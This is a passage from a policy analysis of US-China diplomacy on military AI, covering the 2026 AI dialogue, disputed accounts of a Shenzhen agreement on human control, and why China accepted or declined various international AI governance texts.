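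There was no formal agreement on AI when Xi's visit ended on Friday 25 September (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Late that night, the White House announced an AI dialogue and an incident channel in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China announced both the next day in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

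ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical texts from the two governments. Both describe a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. Both call it the "next" exchange, so the two governments seem to have counted the September talks as the first. It is unclear whether the November round took place.

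The texts also use different names for the technology. The American version uses "super intelligence", or "SI", the Trump administration's term for all AI. Berkowitz reports that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to use this term, but China's announcement uses "AI" throughout. The difference has no practical effect, and China may have just kept its usual term. But it is a reason to be cautious when an American official describes what China agreed to and no Chinese text confirms it.

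Neither announcement connects the dialogue or the incident channel to weapons. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. A hacking program that escaped its makers' control might qualify, or a military drone that attacked the wrong ship. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. This could help if an AI system caused an accident between their armed forces, but it does not set rules for how those forces may use AI.

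China's public comments were mostly about AI in general. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports China's description of the talks three days after Xi's visit. During the visit, two months before the talks in Shenzhen, Xi said AI must develop under human control, according to a Manila Times story reposted as *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

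### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. According to China's readout, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and make sure AI "always remains under human control". The readout does not mention military or nuclear uses of AI.

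The readout also presents the sentence as Xi's own view. By contrast, it says the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship. Its summary of Trump's remarks contains nothing about AI. According to Euronews, Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

Bessent gave a much more specific account the next day, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne reports that he counted the agreement among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

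China's readout mentions no such agreement, and China does not appear to have publicly confirmed or denied Bessent's account. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Bessent may be right even though the two accounts differ. China's short readout of the Lima meeting also left out a sentence on military AI that the foreign ministry's spokesperson included in a fuller account a few hours later. Something similar could have happened in Shenzhen, although no fuller Chinese account is known. Bessent's version is also plausible because China had already said most of what he attributes to Xi in its own papers on military AI.

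There are also reasons to doubt Bessent's account. He is the only named source for the military agreement, had an interest in presenting the trip as a success, and does not run the armed forces that would have to follow the rule. Xi may have made a general remark about human control that Bessent understood, or chose to present, as an agreement about military action. China's silence does little to settle the matter, because even if Bessent had exaggerated, a denial could have sounded like a defence of machines that start wars.

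The safest conclusion is that the presidents discussed human control of AI and that the United States considers military decisions part of what they agreed. It is not known whether China believes it made a promise about its armed forces.

### What counts as "major" and "involved"?

Bessent described the rule in three ways during the interview, and they do not cover the same actions. The table compares them with the Lima sentence and with Xi's words in the Chinese readout.

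| Wording | What it covers | What people must do | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima: "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Control the decision | Both governments' written accounts |
| Bessent: humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes | Every military decision made by AI, large or small | Be involved | US interview |
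| Bessent: AI not "autonomous for major military actions" | Major actions only | Unspecified, but AI may not act alone | US interview |
| Bessent: no "major military operation" launched without a human | The launch of major operations | Be involved | US interview |
| Xi: AI "always remains under human control" | All AI, with no mention of military use | Control the technology | Chinese readout |

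Suppose an admiral orders a blockade and sends out 500 armed drones. Their software chooses which ships to attack, and nobody approves the individual strikes. A person launched the operation, so it satisfies Bessent's third version. Under his first version, each choice of target is arguably a military decision made by AI, so a person should be involved in each one. Whether the operation satisfies the second version depends on whether "major" describes the blockade as a whole or each attack.

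A government could measure "major" by the number of people at risk, the type of weapon, the importance of the target or the danger of escalation. These measures can give different answers. Shooting down one unmanned surveillance aircraft might kill nobody but still start a crisis between the two countries. A cyberattack could cut off a city's electricity without any soldier firing a weapon. Many warships have defensive guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a person might react too slowly. Bessent's first version could require someone to take part in each shot, but the other two versions probably would not.

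"Involved" is no clearer. It could describe an officer who studies the evidence and can reject a strike, or one who takes two seconds to approve a target that software has selected. It might also cover someone who watches a screen and intervenes only if something looks wrong. "Control" is also open to interpretation, but it normally implies that the person can determine the outcome. Bessent's wording therefore covers more actions than the Lima wording but requires less of the people involved.

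Using nuclear weapons is a major military action, so if the presidents agreed to what Bessent described, they also repeated part of the Lima principle, though without its stronger word, "control". This would be an indirect reaffirmation at most, since neither Bessent nor China's readout mentioned Lima.

The first version would also be a surprising promise for the United States to make, since it argues in the Geneva talks that existing law does not require human control. A rule that people must take part in every military decision made by AI would go further, even if it were only a political commitment. Bessent may have been speaking loosely, because his other two versions apply only to major actions.

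### A broader promise without a text

Other governments and journalists could compare two official accounts of the nuclear sentence after Lima, but after Shenzhen they had only Bessent's interview, because China's readout contains no sentence on military AI. If China later used AI in a way that seemed to break the rule, it could say it had never agreed to Bessent's wording, and the United States could do the same.

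An oral understanding suits the United States and China, which had both stayed out of the A Coruña summit's more detailed text nine months earlier. Nothing Bessent described would require either country to publish a policy, answer questions from other states or attend another meeting on military AI. The United States had also voted against UN texts that it feared would lead to international control over its forces, and a private understanding with China involves no international body.

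The episode suggests that both governments will discuss human control beyond nuclear weapons, at least with each other. It does not yet show that China will accept a specific rule for its non-nuclear forces, because the evidence that it would is an American interview.

Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the agreement. AsiaOne reports that three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. If Xi did accept the military rule, he did so without getting relief from export controls, much as he had in Lima.

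In September, the US and Chinese governments published almost identical sentences on the AI dialogue within a day of each other. No matching sentences on military AI are known to have come out of Shenzhen. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

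## Which explains the pattern best: forum, authorship or narrowness?

Each explanation depends on a claim about how governments behave. If authorship matters, officials must think less of a text because a rival wrote it. If narrowness matters, a broader text must have drawbacks for a government even when nobody enforces it. If the forum matters, agreeing to the same words must mean something different in Lima, Seoul and New York. Researchers have tested or modelled parts of these claims, though mostly outside military AI.

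### The same proposal from a rival

During the Cold War, the psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger and their colleagues asked pedestrians in the United States about a plan for drastic cuts in American and Soviet nuclear arms. The plan was always the same, but the researchers varied who they said had proposed it. When they named President Ronald Reagan, 90% of respondents said the plan would favour the United States or treat both sides evenly. The share was 80% when they credited unnamed policy analysts and 44% when they named the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Naming Gorbachev instead of the neutral analysts lowered the share by 36 percentage points, while naming Reagan raised it by 10.

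Ross (1995), in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, used the term reactive devaluation for this tendency to value a proposal less because an adversary made it. The effect can also occur without a foreign enemy. When Stanford University was deciding whether to sell its investments in apartheid South Africa, students liked the plan it eventually chose more when that plan was still hypothetical. In an experiment published in 2002, Ross and other researchers showed Israelis a peace proposal made by their own government. Participants who thought it was Palestinian rated it lower.

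It can also be sensible to value a proposal less because a rival made it. A government that proposes a rule probably expects to gain from it, in ways the other side may not see. Sullivan's remark that Chinese officials see American initiatives to limit a capability as "a trap" fits both the bias and this reasonable suspicion. The experiments show that an author's name can matter a lot to people giving a quick opinion, but they show less about a foreign ministry, whose staff can study a text for months and ask for changes.

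Newer surveys include Chinese respondents. For *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv surveyed 45,135 adults in China, the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and India in mid-2024. Participants compared pairs of proposals for international AI rules. To isolate the effect of authorship, the researchers randomly varied who wrote each proposal, how many countries took part, how strongly it would be enforced and which risk it addressed. The possible authors were the UN, the United States, China, the European Union, or India and Brazil together. People across the six countries preferred a proposal led by the UN.

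That result resembles the Chinese government's stated position, but it does not separate the effect of authorship from that of forum, because a UN-led proposal has both a neutral author and a universal forum. Respondents also favored enforcement, which China's government has not sought for military AI.

Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, ran parallel surveys in the United States and China. People in each country trusted their own government most on AI and the rival government least, with the European Union, technology firms and research institutes in between. This is a plausible basis for reactive devaluation, but Li measured trust in governments and did not test how people react to the same text when it is attributed to different sources.

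### When checking a promise exposes the country that made it

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) try to explain why rivals seldom agree not to build weapons, even though doing so could save them money. Fear of cheating is not enough to explain this, because a country could let inspectors in to show that it was keeping its word. They argue that inspections often reveal too much. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack it.

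In their model, country B could arm in secret, and country A could respond with its own build-up or with war. To avoid this, B promises not to arm and A offers better terms on whatever they are disputing. If A has to rely on its own spies and satellites, a deal is possible only when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

The left side is what B can lose by cheating. S is the value the deal creates by sparing both countries the cost of arming or fighting. The term in brackets is the chance that A finds out, either because the secret programme succeeds and the new weapons become known (probability λ) or because A detects a programme that has not yet succeeded (probability τ). The right side is B's temptation to cheat, where G is the benefit of having the new weapons and k is the cost of the attempt. The factor δ is below 1 because both countries care somewhat less about the next period than the present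 one.

Suppose a secret programme has a 10% chance of success in each period. If A detects 80% of the unsuccessful attempts, the term in brackets is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.82. If A detects only 5% of them, the term falls to about 0.15, so B will keep to the deal only if it is worth far more to B.

Inspections make A more likely to catch B cheating, but they also improve A's prospects in a war. A may then be tempted to break the deal and use what it has learned, so B refuses inspections. If no level of openness both reassures A and keeps B safe, the two countries cannot make a deal.

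Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several historical cases. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the most successful naval limits covered only large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) gives another example. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

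AI in a command system is hard to monitor from outside. Satellites can count China's silos, but they cannot show which program ranks Xi's options or how long his officers have to check a warning. An inspector who could see these things would learn how to disrupt Chinese retaliation. According to Geopolitechs' summary, Jin Liang, the Beijing Daily writer who analysed the A Coruña summit, argues that both powers' military AI involves such sensitive secrets that any international rules would be extremely hard to verify and enforce.

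The theory does not exactly fit the texts on military AI. Coe and Vaynman explain why states fail to agree on limits to arming, but none of the documents China declined provides for inspectors or limits the size of its forces. However, Coe and Vaynman also count voluntary reporting as monitoring, since reports "may enable unintended inferences about undisclosed information". This concern applies to the Political Declaration, whose endorsers promise to publish appropriate information, and to resolution 80/23, in which the General Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies on human control. If China wrote that two officers must confirm every missile warning, for instance, foreign analysts could estimate how quickly it can retaliate. Daley adds that a government has to consider what a rival's future AI systems might infer from stored data, which makes even a dull report riskier.

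The Lima sentence avoids the problem because it provides for no checking. The lack of checking also makes the sentence weak, and meant that China could accept it with little risk.

### What changes with the forum

A meeting between the two presidents gives China equal status and a veto. Neither president could add a word to the Lima statement or arrange a follow-up meeting without the other's consent. China has less control at a summit hosted by others, because the hosts write the first draft and decide what the next summit will build on. If China joins a group of endorsing states late, the existing members have already set the agenda.

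The UN gives China equal status, legitimacy and a large audience of developing countries, but much less control. A majority of the General Assembly can adopt a text over China's objection and put the subject back on the agenda the following year. The forum explanation therefore combines two motives, since China would be seeking control in Lima and recognition at the UN.

The Chinese public may also favour meetings between equals. China Pulse's *Chinese Public Expects to Be Treated as Equals in Trade* (2026) reports that 57% of the Chinese public expected a balanced end to the trade dispute with the United States, 29% expected Washington to make the concessions, and only 5% expected China to make major ones. A joint statement by two presidents fits those expectations better than adding China's name to a list that South Korea or the United States keeps. But the survey concerns trade, and there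 is no evidence that domestic opinion influenced the decision in Lima.

Public opinion is an even less likely source of China's preference for the UN. According to *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an international survey experiment, people in China and the United States were less willing to support international governance of AI than people elsewhere. This is compatible with the finding by Gallego and colleagues, because someone may be lukewarm about international rules and still prefer that the UN write them rather than Washington.

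Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) notes that the two governments' policies also conflict over the UN's role. Its first suggestion for getting around this dispute was an official bilateral dialogue on military AI that would build on the Lima statement.

### Comparing the texts in pairs

None of the texts forms a controlled experiment, but some pairs have enough in common to weaken one explanation or another.

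The Netherlands and South Korea were the main sponsors of both the Seoul Blueprint and UN resolution 80/58, and both texts cover military AI in general. China declined the Blueprint but very probably voted for the resolution 15 months later. This weakens the authorship explanation, because the main sponsors were the same. It strengthens the forum explanation, because the move to the UN is the most obvious change.

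The resolution was also far easier to accept. It had no nuclear clause, and its main practical result was three days of informal talks in Geneva. Voting yes commits a government to less than joining a list of endorsers does. China could have shown stronger support by co-sponsoring the resolution, as 66 other states did, but it is not among the main co-sponsors that Bruun and colleagues list. The United States had reversed its position, so a yes vote let China look more cooperative than its rival.

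The Lima statement and resolution 80/23 both call for human control of nuclear weapons, and Xi was in power throughout the year between them. China, India and Pakistan were among the states that abstained on the resolution, according to Mennesson and Harjani. If a UN setting were enough for China, it should have voted yes. American authorship cannot explain the abstention either, because Mexico wrote the text and the United States opposed it. The narrowness explanation gains support, because the resolution covers entire command systems and asks for published policies.

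China may still insist on helping to write any text about its own nuclear weapons, which would be a form of the authorship explanation. The reasons that nuclear-armed states gave for their votes are consistent with this. Russia wanted the nuclear-weapon states to discuss the subject first. Britain, France and the United States complained that the text left out the benefits AI could bring to command systems. Mennesson and Harjani write that China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states. That could refer to either objection, neither of which is about disclosure. Pakistan came closer to raising disclosure when it said the resolution did not account for how differently nuclear states manage their command systems and disclose information about them.

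The Biden administration wrote both the Political Declaration and the American resolution on civilian AI, finishing them less than five months apart. China stayed out of the declaration but co-sponsored the resolution. This rules out the simplest version of the authorship explanation, in which China rejects whatever the United States writes. China may still object to American authorship, but only when the text concerns its armed forces. The comparison also supports the forum explanation, but the two texts differed in subject and duties as well as forum, and China wanted American support for its own resolution that summer.

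China endorsed the text from the Hague summit but declined the one from Seoul. The forum cannot explain the difference, because the two summits had the same founders and format, and Russia was invited to neither. The United States backed both texts, so authorship can explain it only if Seoul's three extra hosts mattered, and two of them, Kenya and Singapore, are outside the American alliance system. The comparison supports narrowness as an explanation, because the Seoul text added weapons, the use of force and nuclear decisions.

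The narrowness explanation gains less than it first appears to, because the Hague text was also about military AI in general and the Blueprint's duties were only slightly heavier. The Blueprint's mention of the Political Declaration was also new, as was the growing dispute over chips.

The three UN resolutions of 1 December 2025 offer a cleaner comparison than any of these pairs because the forum and date were the same. China very probably supported the text by the Netherlands, a NATO member, and South Korea, an American ally. It abstained on the texts led by Austria and Mexico, neither of which belongs to NATO. This pattern is the opposite of what the authorship explanation predicts. It also counts against the idea that China simply prefers narrow subjects, because the Dutch and South Korean text had the broadest subject of the three. That text also placed the lightest demands on governments.

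### Bletchley and Paris

China has also signed summit texts on AI outside the military field. In November 2023 it joined the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union in the Bletchley Declaration, issued at a British summit on the safety of the most advanced AI models. The signatories recognised that these models could cause serious harm and agreed to study the risks together, but they accepted no rules for their armed forces.

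The Bletchley Declaration came out on 1 November, the day Harris announced the first endorsers of the Political Declaration. Both texts were non-binding, came from outside the UN and had American support, but China joined only the Bletchley Declaration, so neither the date nor the forum can explain its choice. China may have found British authorship easier to accept than American authorship, but Britain is one of Washington's closest allies, and the two texts differ much more in subject than in authorship.

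France organised the Paris summit with India in February 2025. Bruun and colleagues report that 62 states, the African Union and the European Union signed its declaration. China signed, but the United States and Britain refused. The text calls for wider access to AI, more innovation, sustainability and international cooperation. Much of this suits China's message to developing countries. Some campaigners criticised the declaration for promising too little on safety. Observers saw China's signature as a sign that it wanted a larger role in governing AI.

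These cases show that China will accept a text from an invitation-only summit in a NATO country, but they are little evidence of what it would accept for its armed forces. The UN also treats civilian and military AI separately, and limits its new scientific panel and global dialogue on AI to non-military uses.

### All the texts together

The table below extends the comparison to 11 texts. "Fits" means an explanation predicts what China did. The narrowness explanation has two columns because a text can combine a broad subject with light duties. "Light duties" means a text contains no request for governments to disclose information about their armed forces, change military procedures or move towards binding rules. An abstention counts as holding back.

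| Text | China's choice | Forum | Authorship | Narrow subject | Light duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Does not fit | Does not fit | Unclear | Fits |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Stayed out | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| US-drafted UN resolution, March 2024 | Co-sponsored | Fits | Does not fit | Unclear | Fits |
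| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | Stayed out | Fits | Fits | Fits | Unclear |
| Lima statement, 2024 | Affirmed | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Paris declaration, 2025 | Signed | Does not fit | Does not fit | Unclear | Fits |
| Resolution 80/58, military AI, 2025 | Very probably yes | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits |
| Resolution 80/57, autonomous weapons, 2025 | Abstained | Does not fit | Unclear | Does not fit | Fits |
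| Resolution 80/23, AI in NC3, 2025 | Abstained | Does not fit | Unclear | Does not fit | Fits |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | Stayed out | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |

Narrowness is the best of the three explanations, as long as it refers mainly to the duties a text places on governments. Light duties fit China's decisions in ten of the 11 cases, compared with six for the forum and four each for authorship and a narrow subject. A narrow subject alone predicts little, since China held back from two UN texts on single subjects and accepted several that covered AI in general.

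These totals overstate the case for light duties, because knowing that China refused a text makes it easier to call that text demanding. Another reader might judge some of the texts differently. The Political Declaration, for instance, lets each government decide what information is "appropriate" to release, so its duties could count as light. The case for narrowness would then lose one of its main examples.

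The Blueprint is the hardest case for this explanation, and it is half of what needs explaining. China refused it even though it asked for little more than further discussion. The forum alone does not explain the refusal either, because China had accepted the Hague text at the same kind of summit. A combination of explanations is more convincing. The Blueprint extended the series to weapons and nuclear command, recognised an American text and prepared the way for detailed procedures at a summit whose agenda China would not control. China may therefore have judged the text by the duties it expected to come later.

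The forum probably matters because it affects how far a commitment can grow. In Lima, China could limit its commitment to one sentence, but in Seoul it could not prevent the hosts from building on the Blueprint. This also fits the delay before Lima, if China feared that a harmless first step would lead to questions about its forces.

### Timing, Russia and bargaining

Timing helps explain why the Lima statement came just before Biden left office, but it explains much less about which texts China accepted. In 2024 China co-sponsored the American resolution in March, declined the Blueprint in September and affirmed the nuclear sentence in November. Relations with Washington did not change enough between those dates to account for each decision, and at the UN in December 2025 China treated three texts differently on the same day.

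China probably objects to specific duties on its own forces rather than to specific language in general. A preference for vague language is another possible explanation, and it overlaps with the idea of light duties, but China can be very specific when it writes the text itself. Its definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon has five conditions, and its proposed treaty on weapons in space would impose binding limits.

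Solidarity with Russia explains little of the pattern. China endorsed the Hague text and signed the Paris declaration although Russia was not invited to either summit. In Lima, China accepted language that Russia had resisted elsewhere, and in December 2025 it did not vote against any of the three UN texts that Russia opposed. Concern for Russia may have made China slower to agree in Lima, as Sullivan suggests, or more inclined to abstain than vote yes on the NC3 text, but it did not decide the outcome.

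China might also have withheld its support to gain something on Taiwan or chips. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes a related fear that seeming too eager for arms control may convince the other side that it can demand concessions in unrelated political disputes. It also suggests that some Russian officials would want to hold back nuclear arms control as leverage in talks on Ukraine. China openly did something similar in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear talks over American arms sales to Taiwan.

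Bargaining explains the suspended talks better than it explains China's choices on the AI texts. If China was using human control of nuclear weapons as leverage, it gave that up in Lima for no known concession on either issue. Abstaining on Mexico's resolution could not have put pressure on Washington, because the United States opposed the same resolution. China also signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks after the United States tightened its chip controls, which suggests that it can keep AI texts separate from that dispute.

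### Russia, India and the United States

India has often made the same choices as China, although it is not a military rival of the United States. It stayed out of the Blueprint, had not endorsed the Political Declaration by March 2024, and abstained on the NC3 resolution. Bruun and colleagues report that India had reservations in the Geneva talks about the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". It also wanted to limit the discussion to weapons that can identify, select and engage targets, a narrower group than most states preferred. Yet India helped France organise the Paris summit.

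India's record weakens explanations that depend on rivalry with Washington. A nuclear-armed country that is building up its military AI has reasons to avoid detailed commitments, whoever proposes them. But India and China do not share every motive, and India may have stayed out of some texts because China did.

Russia is harder to compare because it had no REAIM text to refuse in The Hague or Seoul. At the UN it is more hostile than China. It argues that nuclear powers should lead any discussion of AI in nuclear forces, which is a clear preference about the forum. China's votes suggest some sympathy with that view, but also a greater wish to look cooperative.

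American behaviour has changed more than China's. Under Biden, the United States promoted broad texts that it or its allies had written. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes how quickly this ended. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI safety within hours of taking office in January 2025, and weeks later the United States refused the Paris declaration. That September it told the Security Council that global governance would stifle innovation, and the next day it stayed away from the launch of the UN's dialogue on AI. It has kept discussing AI with China bilaterally.

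Like China, the United States now seems to prefer a short understanding between two leaders to a longer text that many states can interpret and extend. The resemblance is limited, because China still supports some UN texts on AI, while the United States opposed all three on military uses in 2025. But China, the United States, Britain and France have all affirmed human control of nuclear weapons and then withheld support from a UN resolution that would have had them explain how they ensure it. For that resolution, at least, having nuclear weapons predicts a state's vote better than anything particular to China does.

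### What the comparisons cannot separate

Eleven texts are too few for statistical analysis, and they are not independent. The Pathways build on the Blueprint, and resolution 80/23 cites Lima, so China's decision on one text may have shaped its decision on the next.

Lima and Seoul, the two cases that prompted the question, are among the least useful for answering it. The forum, authorship and narrow wording all favoured acceptance in Lima, while the forum, authorship and broad subject of the Blueprint all favoured refusal in Seoul. China may have had several sufficient reasons for each decision, in which case removing one would not have changed the outcome. None of the texts combines American authorship and a military subject with light duties in a forum that China prefers, so the weaker version of the authorship explanation remains largely untested.

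China has not published its reasoning for these choices, apart from general statements of principle and short explanations of its UN votes. Its officials may also have disagreed. A diplomat who wanted credit for cooperation and a general who wanted secrecy could both have accepted the Lima sentence, and the public record would look the same whichever of them prevailed.
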